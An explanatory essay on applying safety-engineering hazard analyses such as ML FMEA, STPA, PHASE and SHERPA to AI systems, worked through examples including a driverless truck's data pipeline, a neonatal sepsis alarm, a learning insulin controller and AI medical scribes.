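A developer can run the sanity check before the vehicle enters the water. But the trace shows only that a bad setting could lead to a crash, and the same worksheets also link wrong labels to low accuracy. To find out which matters here, developers could retrain the model, changing only the setting, and test both versions on the same obstacles. HILLS does not include such an experiment.

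The rule for connecting the levels is also weak. Qi, Conmy and colleagues suggest looking for shared guide words. At the system level, "no action" means that the camera sends nothing and the current pushes the vehicle off course. It shares the word "no" with "no localisation" at the lifecycle level, so the team should consider whether the two are causally related. They probably are, since the model can't locate anything without an image. But "misclassification" and "wrong extracting" share no guide word, and an analyst has to know how the model works to connect them. Qi, Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that experts choose guide words subjectively and that the rule works only when the words are identical.

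They also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each item depends on the items connected to it. A team could use one to estimate how much a data problem raises the chance of a wrong output. The published probabilities are illustrative, however, and the authors describe the network's practical use as an open challenge.

### Development decisions as control actions

Three of the five HILLS authors then extended STPA, which looks for commands that lead to a hazard when given, withheld or mistimed. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Its table lists only two that modelled development as well as operation, and it found none that looked inside the model.

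Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds developers' decisions to the diagram of who controls what. They applied it to an automatic emergency brake whose model learns by trial and error, mostly in simulation. A reward function scores the model's choices. STPA treats writing that function as a control action by the developer, so an incomplete reward function is an unsafe control action. For instance, a developer might penalise collisions with the car in front but not with the car behind, and the model might learn to brake hard at shadows.

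An ordinary STPA would show that the brake controller can send the wrong signal. With DeepSTPA, the team can trace that signal back through deployment, evaluation and training to the reward function, or down into the layers of the model. This gives the team more places to intervene, but some of the resulting requirements are hard to connect with safe braking. For example, the requirements for an error in the model's estimate of how good each action is include varying the training data and replaying past experience during training. A developer could adopt both of these common techniques and still produce a car that brakes late. A constraint on the car itself, such as a minimum distance from the obstacle when it stops, is easier to test.

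Qi, Dong and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with a published STPA of an emergency brake. They rated the older method's coverage of hazards and causes "partial" and their own "comprehensive", though their method takes more time and is more difficult. They found this unsurprising, because a diagram with more control actions yields more unsafe ones. But a longer list of hazards doesn't necessarily predict failures better, and the comparison relied on their own ratings instead of records of braking failures. They also applied DeepSTPA to object detection on an underwater vehicle, so DeepSTPA is more a successor to HILLS than an independent test of it.

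### A truck's model as a factory product

Car makers have long used process FMEA to examine the steps of manufacturing. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies it to machine learning, with the trained model as the product. It divides the work into eleven steps, from requesting and collecting data, through training and deployment, to analysing feedback from the field. At Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), Schmitt summed up the idea as "if we have a quality process we'll have a quality model".

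Five of the six authors worked for Torc Robotics, which develops driverless trucks. The sixth, Bodo Seifert, worked for the inspection company TÜV Rheinland and had left Torc about a year before the event. The authors propose using a completed worksheet as evidence in a safety case, the documented argument that a product is safe enough to use. Torc would benefit if safety reviewers accepted such evidence. However, the authors publish their template openly for others to correct, and say it should be only one part of a wider safety case.

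The template comes with the steps, failure modes, causes and controls filled in. The team adds the effects on its own product, the ratings and the person responsible. For data collection, the paper warns of too little data, of manual recordings that don't match the request, and of data that are out of date. The last of these could produce the following row for a truck:

| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
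|---|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Collect data | Paper |
| Failure mode | The model learns from outdated information, for example after a change of season | Paper |
| Cause | Collection runs late or takes too long | Paper |
| Effect on the truck | It recognises a stopped car too late in falling snow | Invented |
| Control | Specify the places, seasons, times of day and weather to record | Paper |
| Check on the control | Compare hours of snow in the data with winter weather on the route | Invented |
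| Owner | Head of data collection | Invented |

The team has no basis for rating severity without the invented entry for the effect on the truck. It also needs the invented check, because otherwise it may write a rule about seasons and never find out that the winter recordings failed.

Some of the prefilled controls don't fit their failures. For an unsuitable choice of algorithm, the 2025 paper recommends an automated search for the best training settings, which would tune that algorithm but not replace it. Torc's presentation of the method recommends a better control, which is to train several kinds of model and compare them. For poorly chosen input features, the paper recommends documenting every transformation of the data. Those records help someone find the mistake later but don't correct it. A team that uses the template as a checklist, as Schmitt and colleagues suggest, should confirm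 that each control addresses its failure before relying on it.

### Defects are easier to count than crashes

A pipeline analysis partly eases the shortage of failure data, because a truck developer with no crashes to study can still check how many of its millions of images have the wrong label. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) defines the occurrence ratings in a clinical process FMEA by frequency, from below 0.01% for an unlikely failure to above 5% for an inevitable one. If a truck team rechecks 1,000 labels and finds 12 wrong, it can base its rating on an estimated frequency of 1.2%.

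By the rule of three, showing that the label error rate is below 0.01% would require rechecking about 30,000 labels and finding no errors. This is tedious but possible, provided that the checkers don't repeat the labellers' mistakes. The team can also test its error detection by planting 100 wrong labels and counting how many the checks miss. The medical paper likewise bases its detection ratings on the probability that a failure goes undetected, with the worst rating for probabilities above 20%. It warns against reusing its example ratings elsewhere because they were made for a generic process.

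But a 1.2% frequency of wrong labels does not translate directly into a count of dangerous mistakes on the road. If the 12 wrong labels are scattered over ordinary cars, the model will probably learn what a car looks like from the correctly labelled ones. If all 12 belong to overturned lorries, and the data contain hardly any other overturned lorries, the model may learn to ignore them.

The team could measure the effect of a defect by training two models, one with the snow recordings and one without, and testing both on snow drives that neither has seen. Suppose the model without the recordings misses 4% of stopped cars in snow, the other misses 1%, and 5% of the stopped cars on the route appear in snow. If the models perform equally well in other weather, the gap in the data adds

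0.05 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 0.0015

or 1.5 missed cars per thousand. Safeguards outside the model, such as radar, may still prevent a collision. Large models are expensive to train twice, so a team would probably reserve such experiments for the defects it considers most severe.

### Retraining

Retraining is a strong reason to repeat a hazard analysis, because it changes the system even if the truck and its route stay the same. Qi, Dong and colleagues describe development as a spiral, in which data from a model in service help train the next one. Schmitt and colleagues recommend regular retraining and monitoring for drift, but advise against letting a model learn while in service, because it could pick up untested behaviour. Under that rule, every new model has to pass through the pipeline, which is a good time for the team to revisit the worksheet.

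The worksheet's list of possible failures may still be valid after retraining, but last year's evidence about them is not. If the developer adds winter recordings to close the gap in the example, it needs to recheck the labels, since new labellers may follow different rules. It also needs to repeat the dry-weather tests, because the new model may have become worse in those conditions. The authors note that sensor firmware changes during development, so old and new recordings may differ even if they come from the same kind of sensor.

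Data from service can hide gaps as well as fill them. If the operator keeps its trucks off the road in heavy snow, the fleet will record thousands of hours in good weather and almost none in the conditions that the model handles badly. A team that counted only the total hours would conclude that its data had improved.

How often a team can repeat the analysis depends on its size. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to three parts of the development pipeline for text-to-image models, and its lead author needed 10 to 12 hours to apply one method to one part. If each of the eleven steps in the truck pipeline took as long, a full pass would take about three working weeks. A team that retrains every month would probably review only the steps that had changed and those that depend on them. A new camera would affect nearly all eleven steps, while a new drift alarm might affect only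 the last.

A failure on the road is another reason to reopen the analysis. Schmitt and colleagues suggest going back through the template to find a step that the team did not handle well enough, then updating the template. Qi, Conmy and colleagues likewise propose using HILLS after an accident, with recordings of what the vehicle did. In hindsight, almost any crash involving a trained model can be blamed on insufficient data. Such an explanation is more useful if the team predicts that a specific change to the data will fix the fault, and then tests the prediction.

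### Evidence from the field

The three methods rest mainly on expert judgement and general knowledge of machine learning, which is often sound. For example, developers know that a model can memorise its training data and fail on new data, and that testing it on unseen data will reveal this. Schmitt and colleagues say that machine-learning experts already know most of the controls in their method and apply them when a model's performance changes. Their contribution is to arrange the controls so that a team considers them in advance. But none of the three papers measures how much a particular defect in the pipeline changes a vehicle's behaviour, or compares its list of hazards with problems that occurred in service. The 2025 truck paper leaves a proof of concept to future work.

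A year later, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) described applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots and added two steps to the pipeline. One, "Step Zero", defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. This fixes a weakness of the original, which began with requests for data before the team had established which mistakes would be dangerous. The other covers how to construct the correct answers or rewards from which a model learns. HILLS had treated labelling as a separate node in 2022, but the original eleven steps included no separate step for it.

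The authors also wrote new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning. In the abstract, they call the method "proven" and cite its applications and its fit with safety standards, but they don't mention any comparison with field failures. That comparison would require a worksheet that the team dated and froze before release, and a record of later problems, including those that matched no row in the worksheet.

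## A sepsis alarm and an insulin pump: analysing unsafe control

A hospital in the Netherlands is developing a model that estimates how likely a premature baby is to have late-onset sepsis, a severe infection that begins after the first week of life. The symptoms of sepsis resemble those of other conditions in newborns, and laboratory tests often confirm it only when it is well advanced. So doctors often prescribe antibiotics as soon as they suspect it, although the drugs have side effects. The developers want the model to warn doctors before they would suspect sepsis themselves.

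Suppose the developers have checked every label and tested the model on babies it has never seen, as a good pipeline analysis would recommend. A baby could still go untreated because the doctor on duty has seen so many false alarms that she ignores a true one. The model has met its specification, and the cause is the interaction between the doctor and the alarm. Leveson and Thomas developed the STPA method to find such causes, and Qi, Dong and colleagues extended it for their emergency brake.

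### Safety as a matter of control

Older methods divide a system into parts, examine each part and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together and don't affect each other through feedback. They describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose rudder pedals often broke, though the same pedals in a real aircraft did not. An engineer who examined only the pedals might have ordered stronger ones. But the simulator's software left out the slight dip of the nose that pilots feel when an aircraft stops, so pilots braked harder and for longer in the simulator. The best remedy was to add the missing feedback.

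STPA therefore describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person, team or program) sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. For example, a doctor (the controller) prescribes antibiotics (the control action) for a baby (the controlled process) and reads the laboratory results (the feedback). She acts on her beliefs about the baby, which engineers call her process model or mental model.

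Software also has a process model, and that model can be wrong even when every part works. Leveson and Thomas cite the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose legs carried sensors to detect the ground. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, as expected, but the software requirements didn't cover this. The program registered a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

An STPA has four steps. The team lists losses and hazards, draws the control loops, looks for control actions that would lead to a hazard, and works out why a controller might take them. The team needs to know who or what makes each decision and on what information, but it doesn't need failure rates.

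### Three AI systems and nine diagrams

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems and used the experience to write a guideline called PHASE, which they have since revised. The first system is a sepsis alarm that uses a regression model, and a doctor decides how to respond to its warnings. The second is an insulin controller, under development in Canada, that learns doses by trial and error and sets them without human approval. The third case covers text-to-image tools, which a filmmaker might use to draw storyboards for a client.

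The lead author drew three boundaries for each system and one control diagram for each boundary, nine diagrams in all. She then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and her co-authors reviewed the analyses.

| System | Where the information came from | Boundaries | Unsafe control actions reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm | A meeting with the developer and a data scientist; a published paper | Data; model development; clinical use | 9, 12 and 12 |
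| Insulin controller | Regular meetings with two researchers over more than half a year | The device; design of the model; patient care | 17 for the device |
| Storyboard tools | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants | Data; joining models into a product; use by an artist | 22, 16 and 9 |

The sepsis case has the least evidence behind it. Rismani and colleagues report no interviews with the nurses and parents whom the alarm would affect. The hospital also runs the model in shadow mode, which means it makes predictions about current patients but doctors don't use them. Nobody has yet observed doctors using the predictions, so the analysis of clinical use describes how they might behave.

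### Losses and hazards on the ward

Rismani and colleagues list four losses for the sepsis alarm: death or injury of a baby, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation and loss of the patient's privacy. Their supplement adds a fifth, loss of quality. They then draw the boundaries around activities that people can control, such as choosing the data, because developers don't decide what a model learns from that data.

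The team needs to know how doctors work to recognise one hazard within the data boundary. The training data might include measurements that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. If doctors order a certain blood test mainly for babies who worry them, a model can learn to treat the order itself as a sign of infection. The model would score well on past records, but on the ward it would raise the alarm only after the doctor was already worried.

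For clinical use, the hazards are that a doctor misunderstands the model's output, wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, or diagnoses sepsis too late. These don't quite follow the handbook, in which Leveson and Thomas advise teams to describe each hazard as a state of the whole system without naming any of its parts. The doctor's misunderstanding is a possible cause of a hazard. "An infected baby goes untreated" and "a healthy baby receives antibiotics" would fit the advice better. The first would also cover other causes, such as the laboratory losing a blood sample.

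### When the alarm gives the orders

The control diagram for clinical use depends on whether the hospital requires doctors to follow the alarm. If doctors may use it as they see fit, the doctor is at the top of the diagram. Her two control actions are to order a blood test and to diagnose and prescribe, and the alarm is feedback that helps her decide. If doctors must follow it, Rismani and colleagues move the alarm system above the doctor, and raising the alarm becomes a third control action.

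A hospital could make this change with a memo, without modifying the software. A doctor who could previously dismiss a false alarm because she saw that the baby was well would now have to respond to it, so her judgement would no longer protect the baby from needless treatment. A safety argument that relied on a clinician making the final decision would then be out of date.

Leveson and Thomas say that mistaking a control action for feedback usually makes little difference to the results, because the last step of STPA also covers missing and late feedback. The team would indeed find a missing alarm with either diagram. But the diagrams suggest different remedies for a false alarm, because only one of them includes somebody who can overrule it.

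The handbook also ties control to authority and to decisions made for a purpose. By that definition, the hospital's managers are in control when they make the alarm mandatory, and the diagram should include them. The team could then ask when the managers' order would be unsafe, for instance if nobody has tested the model on that ward's patients. Rismani and colleagues also leave out nurses and parents to keep the diagram simple. Leaving out nurses matters if a nurse hears the alarm and decides whether to call the doctor.

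### Four ways to raise an alarm unsafely

In the third step, the team asks how each control action could lead to a hazard. STPA has four types of unsafe control action. A controller may fail to give a command, give it when it should not, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For each unsafe control action, the team records the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard that would follow. The context is essential because engineers would not include an action in the design if it were always unsafe.

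Rismani and colleagues found twelve unsafe control actions in clinical use, across the blood test, the diagnosis and the alarm. The table covers only the alarm. Its first two columns follow their analysis, and the last two are invented examples of how a team might continue.

| Type | Entry in the paper | Possible context (invented) | Possible requirement (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | No alarm although the risk is high | A sensor has come loose and the model receives no data | The screen shows when monitoring has stopped |
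| Given when unsafe | False alarm | A recent operation has changed the baby's heart rate | The doctor can see which measurements raised the score |
| Wrong time or order | Late alarm | The doctor has already ordered a blood test | Tests compare the time of each alarm with the doctor's first suspicion |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Too many alarms | The score dips and the alarm clears before anyone sees it | The alarm stays on until somebody acknowledges it |

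"Too many alarms" fits awkwardly in the last row, since Leveson and Thomas reserve that type for actions with a duration, such as braking. It would fit better under "given when unsafe", as a form of excessive warning. The invented example does concern duration, and a team that filled the row with "too many alarms" might have missed it.

Leveson and Thomas also ask that the context column describe the actual conditions. "No alarm when the baby has sepsis" is correct, but "no alarm when the model scores the baby as healthy" already names a cause, which might lead the team to overlook others, such as the loose sensor. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but this claim covers only the types, so an analyst who has never worked on a ward might still not think of the operation or the loose sensor.

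Existing safeguards don't remove an entry from the list. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method, so the missing alarm stays on the list even if nurses check every baby each hour. The protection-layer worksheet for the factory vehicle, by contrast, counted each safeguard as removing a share of the risk.

### Why a good alarm might go unheeded

In the fourth step, the team asks what could cause each unsafe action. They check each part of the control loop for wrong or missing feedback, mistaken beliefs, poor decision rules and broken equipment. For example, a doctor may take no alarm to mean that a baby is safe, when the model has missed the infection. She may also misread an alarm because it doesn't explain what raised the score.

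Rismani and colleagues also describe alarm fatigue, in which frequent false alarms lead staff to ignore or switch off the system. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a ward cares for babies for a total of 1,000 days, counting each baby separately, and sepsis begins on 10 of those days. The alarm sounds for 8 of the 10 cases and on 5% of the other 990 days, or about 50 times. Of the roughly 58 alarms, 8 are true, about one in seven. If doctors come to ignore half of all alarms, true or false, they will respond to about 4 of the 10 cases, even though the model would still detect 8 if it were tested again.

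The developers could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss more infections. The best threshold also depends on how many false alarms the staff will tolerate, so the developers can't choose it from the model's accuracy alone. They can analyse the whole loop to turn this tolerance into a requirement, such as a maximum number of false alarms per shift, agreed with the ward and measured in service.

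Investigators can use the same diagram after something has gone wrong. If a doctor misdiagnoses a baby, they can check whether the training data lacked similar babies, the developers trained the model badly, or the doctor misunderstood the alarm. Several may be true at once. Rismani and colleagues argue that separating the causes this way also shows who can fix each problem, which a general finding of "poor accuracy" would not.

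### Insulin without a doctor in the loop

In the insulin system, a monitor measures the patient's blood sugar, the learned controller sets the size and timing of each dose, and a pump delivers it. Rismani and colleagues name two hazards, too large a dose and too small a dose. In their diagram, the patient receives insulin and supplies readings but has no direct way to correct the controller or the pump.

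A doctor can dismiss a false sepsis alarm before it affects a baby, unless the hospital has made responding to the alarm mandatory, but a wrong insulin dose goes straight into the patient. The controller also chooses each dose from the glucose monitor's readings and has no other evidence of the dose's effect. If the monitor reads too high, the controller orders too much insulin and the patient's blood sugar falls, but the monitor may still report that it is high. A doctor at the bedside might notice that the patient was sweating and confused.

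A patient could receive an overdose even if the monitor works, because insulin takes time to act. Suppose a crude controller reads the monitor every five minutes and orders half a unit whenever blood sugar is high. If a dose takes half an hour to affect the readings, the controller will order six doses, or three units, before the first one shows an effect. Each dose looks right for the latest reading, but together they may be far too much. In STPA's terms, the controller gives a dose while earlier doses have yet to act. The team could then require the controller to keep track of the insulin still at work in the body.

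Rismani and colleagues list seven possible causes for the device's unsafe actions, including a badly designed reward function, a damaged pump and a monitor that takes readings too often or too rarely. They don't list the delay, though poor design or training of the controller could produce the same overdose. The list includes both faults that a technician could find in one part and mismatches between parts that each work as designed.

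Without a doctor to catch a wrong dose, the device needs other safeguards that act in time. For example, the pump could enforce an hourly limit regardless of the controller's commands, and the patient could have a stop button. The limit would still work if the glucose monitor were wrong, provided the pump doesn't use the monitor's readings to set it. The stop button, however, would only help when the patient is awake to press it.

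Doctors and carers also appear in the diagram for patient care, where they make slower decisions. A doctor may prescribe the device for an unsuitable patient, or a carer may misread an alert and fail to step in. The diagram for designing the model adds the developer, who might choose a reward that favours quick drops in blood sugar over long-term health. The developer might also train the controller on simulated patients who are too similar, which would defeat part of the project's purpose. Clinical trials often exclude people with other illnesses and people from minorities, so standard doses may suit these groups less well, and the researchers hope that a learning controller will adapt to each person.

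### Social losses

A storyboard tool is unlikely to cause deaths, so its analysis starts from other losses. Rismani and colleagues list losses of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. For the insulin controller, they include losses of comfort and autonomy. Teams using PHASE are meant to consider safety, performance and social harm, consult published lists of algorithmic harms and learn what the affected people value. PHASE recommends listing four to six losses and no more than ten.

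Leveson and Thomas already let teams consider anything stakeholders value, and their examples of losses include leaked information and lost customer satisfaction. PHASE therefore changes where a team looks for losses more than how the method works. Listing the losses first also makes it easier for outsiders to object that the team has left something out.

The storyboard case applies the four types of unsafe action to teams of people. One team sets the rules for filters that block harmful prompts and images, and another builds the product. If the first team has too many reviews to finish, it may deliver its rules after the launch date, and the product team may reuse thresholds from an older product. The late rules are a control action given too late. A filter that is too loose lets harmful pictures through, but one that is too strict may block legitimate prompts, including some that are common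 in marginalised communities. Analysts can use STPA to find this conflict between losses, but the stakeholders have to decide how much of one loss they will accept to avoid the other.

These tools also have so many uses that "use of the demo" is too vague a boundary for the analysis. Rismani and colleagues narrowed it to one filmmaker making a video for one client. This made the hazards specific enough to control, but the results don't automatically apply to a teacher or propagandist using the same tool.

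### Models that change after the analysis

PHASE also adds causes that arise when a model or its use changes faster than its safeguards. As a hypothetical example, suppose the Dutch hospital starts using its alarm and later retrains the model on the new records. Some babies will have received antibiotics early because of an alarm, and their blood tests may never have confirmed an infection. If the records label these babies as healthy, the new model may learn not to raise an alarm for babies like them. This could happen even if no developer is careless and no part breaks, because the model's warnings affect its own future training data.

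Under the guideline, teams should update the analysis as the product changes, especially when the control diagram changes. But retraining can leave the diagram unchanged, so a team that watches only the diagram would miss it. The team could write an assumption beside each arrow, such as "a negative blood test means that the baby was never infected", and review the analysis whenever an assumption stops being true.

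European law will make some of this work compulsory. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system, which means identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reducing them, testing the result and repeating the process throughout the system's life. A postponement that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

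### What practitioners thought of it

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues asked 30 people at six companies what they thought of FMEA and STPA. The participants were 11 researchers, 9 analysts or advisers, 8 managers and 2 engineers, all working on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for about ten. She alternated the order of the methods between interviews.

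The participants thought both methods would bring structure to work that was often improvised. They found FMEA more familiar, but said it gave them no systematic way to think about how people and models interact. They liked that STPA starts from people and losses, and one praised the "quadrant logic" of its four types of unsafe action. Some doubted that arrows for control and feedback could represent social relations accurately, and others asked how either method would work for a model with no defined use. A partial answer, as in the storyboard case, is to analyse one use at a time.

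Participants worried most about whether teams would adopt the methods. Product teams earn credit for launches, and one product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Participants expected STPA to need more training and more cooperation between teams than FMEA, and they wanted concrete evidence of its benefits before exploring it.

These were first impressions from people without a background in safety engineering, most of them at large companies in North America. The interviews left too little time for useful comments on loss scenarios, the step in which an STPA team works out causes. The study is therefore good evidence about what might stop companies from using the methods, but it only weakly supports conclusions about how well either method would work once people had learned it.

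### The case for STPA and the objections

STPA suits new AI systems because a team can begin before the system has a failure record, or even a finished design. It also covers people, software and organisations in one analysis, so the team can find harm caused by their interactions. Leveson and Thomas make the stronger claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and more, and that it cost much less. But they invented or teach the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations instead of giving the results.

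Their claim about effort conflicts with the complaint that STPA is laborious. Each part of the text-to-image analysis took 10 to 12 hours. At that rate, all nine diagrams would take 90 to 108 hours, or roughly two and a half working weeks, plus the interviews and meetings. PHASE suggests starting with four or five control actions and expecting two to five causes for each unsafe one. If each of five actions has one unsafe version of each of the four types, there are 20 entries and 40 to 100 causes to examine. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) says users also need training and practice with a qualified instructor. A team can save time by starting with a small diagram and adding detail only where the hazards are serious. Language models can also draft entries, though somebody still has to check them.

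The result also depends on who does the analysis. One analyst may leave the nurse out of the diagram, while another may base half the findings on her. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that several people with different backgrounds work separately and compare their lists, although one person led all three analyses in their own study. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), Thomas proposes another remedy, a more formal structure for writing down causes, designed to help newcomers who get stuck and reviewers who look for gaps. Reviewers can use this structure to spot an empty row for the alarm, but it won't show them that the nurse is missing from the diagram.

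Another objection is that STPA produces a long list without ranking it. Leveson and Thomas reply that every finding can be traced to a loss, so a team can rank the losses and sort the findings by them. This works poorly for the two medical systems, because sorting by the worst loss would put everything at the top. All three hazards in the clinical use of the sepsis alarm can lead to a baby's death or injury, and both hazards of the insulin device connect to every loss on its list. VTT, a Finnish research centre, treats prioritisation as an extension of the basic method. A team could also start with causes that lead to several unsafe actions, such as a faulty glucose monitor, or with causes that no existing safeguard would catch.

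The most serious objection to the PHASE study is that it doesn't compare its findings with what happened in use. Such a comparison is difficult because a team that finds a hazard should remove it, and its prediction will then look wrong. Other researchers have measured STPA's validity on different systems, but the sepsis project could test its own analysis. While the model is in shadow mode, the hospital could freeze the list of unsafe actions and record how often the model misses an infection, warns too late or raises a false alarm. Shadow mode cannot show whether doctors misread alarms, grow tired of them or assume a patient is safe when there is no alarm, because they don't use the predictions. To test those parts of the analysis, the hospital would need a supervised trial in which doctors see the alarms and continue their usual checks.

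## An AI scribe in the clinic: analysing the work step by step

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note, which a doctor then reads, corrects and signs. The doctor's check is the main safeguard against a wrong draft. A control diagram like the ones for the sepsis alarm would show this check as a single arrow, but to find how it could fail, an analyst needs more detail, such as when the doctor reads the draft and what she compares it with. The analyst can get this detail through task analysis, which involves breaking a job into steps and looking for possible errors in each one.

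The aim is to find errors that the design of the work makes likely. Stanton and Baber recall in *Error by design* that in the 1940s Chapanis investigated why pilots often retracted the landing gear after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. He found that the landing gear and flap switches were identical and side by side. He proposed either separating and marking the switches or disabling the landing gear switch after landing.

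### Goals, steps and plans

In a hierarchical task analysis, the analyst records a person's goal, the steps that achieve it (the operations) and the order in which the person does them (the plan). The analyst splits each step into smaller ones until they are small enough to examine for errors. This requires watching the work or talking to the people who do it, but no failure data.

The example here is constructed, and it describes an imagined general practice in England. The goal is an accurate, signed note in the right patient's record. There are seven steps:

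| Step | Who does it | Type | A credible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tell the patient about the recording and ask for objections | Doctor | Communication | Tells the patient but not the daughter who came with her |
| 2. Record the consultation | Doctor | Action | Starts the recording after the patient has described her main symptom |
| 3. Draft the note | AI | Communication | Puts the wrong dose in the plan |
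| 4. Check the draft | Doctor | Checking | Reads the history but skims the treatment plan |
| 5. Edit the draft | Doctor | Action | Corrects the dose in the note but not in the letter to the patient |
| 6. Sign the note | Doctor | Action | Signs without rereading the edited version |
| 7. Transfer the note to the record | Doctor | Action | Pastes it into the next patient's record |

The plan is to do steps 1 to 4 in order. If the patient objects at step 1, the doctor types the note by hand. If she finds an error at step 4, she does step 5 and returns to step 4. Once the note is right, she does steps 6 and 7. Writing the plan down exposes errors in the order of steps, such as signing an edited note without checking it again.

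The second column matters more when software does part of the job. *AI Agents and Human Performance* recommends stating whether a person or an AI system does each step and where information passes between them. The paper comes from Human Reliability, a consultancy that sells this kind of analysis.

### From a step to an error

The third column comes from the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), which Embrey published in 1986. The analyst sorts each bottom-level step into one of five types: action, retrieval of information, checking, selection or communication. Each type has a list of possible errors. For example, a person may leave out a check, leave it unfinished, check the wrong thing or check at the wrong time. The analyst keeps the errors that could credibly happen, with help from somebody who knows the job.

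For each credible error, the analyst records the form it would take, its consequence, the chance of recovering from it at a later step, its probability, its criticality and a remedy. The probability is ordinal, usually low, medium or high. SHERPA does not multiply it by anything, so it avoids the risk priority number's mistake of treating ordinal ratings as quantities, though the ratings still come from judgement. Stanton and Baber warn that different analysts may make different predictions about the same task, and they went on to compare SHERPA's predictions with observed errors.

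The table of seven steps contains no retrieval or selection because "draft the note" combines several smaller steps. The AI system turns speech into text (retrieval), chooses what belongs in the note (selection) and writes it up (communication). *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of a scribe in a heart clinic, reports errors at different points in this process. The scribe once transcribed pantoprazole, a stomach drug, as the Dutch word for plant care. Another draft advised the patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only described a history of cancer. A better microphone might prevent the first error but not the second, so the team should split the step before choosing remedies.

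The doctor's check also includes a retrieval step, since she needs something to compare the draft with. If she relies on her memory, she can only catch errors in what she remembers. A transcript helps, but a word the scribe misheard may be wrong in both the transcript and the draft.

### Two rows in full

Suppose a patient has been dizzy and has fallen, so her doctor cuts her blood pressure drug, ramipril, from 10 mg a day to 5 mg. The draft note lists 10 mg. The doctor is running late, reads most of the note and signs it. The completed rows for steps 3 and 4 might look like this:

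| SHERPA entry | Step 3: AI drafts the note | Step 4: doctor checks the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Type of error | Wrong information communicated | Check left incomplete |
| Description | The plan lists ramipril 10 mg instead of 5 mg | The doctor reads the history and diagnosis but skims the plan |
| Consequence | The doctor receives a wrong draft | The wrong dose enters the record, a colleague renews it and the patient may fall again |
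| Recovery | At step 4, if the doctor notices | No later step; the patient or a pharmacist might notice |
| Probability | Medium: audits have found wrong doses | Unknown; treat as medium until measured |
| Criticality | High if step 4 fails | High |
| Remedy | Compare each dose with the prescription the doctor has just issued | Require the doctor to confirm each drug and dose beside the matching words in the transcript |

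The example is invented, but similar errors have happened. Yazdany, a rheumatologist in San Francisco, describes a patient who had serious side effects from the drug tacrolimus. She and the patient decided to stop it, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

The second row shows how much depends on the doctor catching the error at step 4. A team that completed only the first row might find that check reassuring. A pharmacist has little reason to question 10 mg, because it is an ordinary dose and matches the patient's earlier prescriptions. Software that compared the draft with her old prescription would find no discrepancy either. The proposed remedy for step 3 works only if the doctor issues the new prescription first, so the team would have to add that requirement to the plan.

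"Unknown" is a better entry than "low" for the probability of step 4. Analysts often choose "low" when they know of no previous case, but an absence of reports is weak evidence if people don't notice or report the errors. HSSIB, which investigates safety problems in English health care, finds signs in *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* that the routes for recognising and reporting AI-related incidents are not yet mature.

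A reminder to check carefully would be easier to add but less effective. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the MHRA, Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator, calls warnings the lowest level of risk reduction and tells manufacturers to change the design or add other protection first.

### How often the drafts are wrong

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Some were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, some were American encounters, and the researchers wrote the rest. A language model searched the resulting 565 notes for errors, and two models from different companies then tried to refute each error the first model considered important. At least one important error survived in 31.3% of the notes. The share fell to 24.8% when invented identities and dates, which access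 to a patient record might have prevented, were excluded.

The errors can help an analyst fill in the "AI drafts" row. In one consultation the doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose. Another note recorded a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to arrange it. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations.

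The headline rate is less useful because it depends on how strictly the reviewers judge. When Fox and colleagues gave the same reviewing model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in their sample contained an error. Two clinicians, working on separate samples, upheld 32 of 33 errors that had survived review, but they also judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be genuine. Either the strict standard leaves out many real errors, or clinicians tend to accept whatever a reviewer flags. A SHERPA team can still use the examples, because it mainly needs to know which errors are credible.

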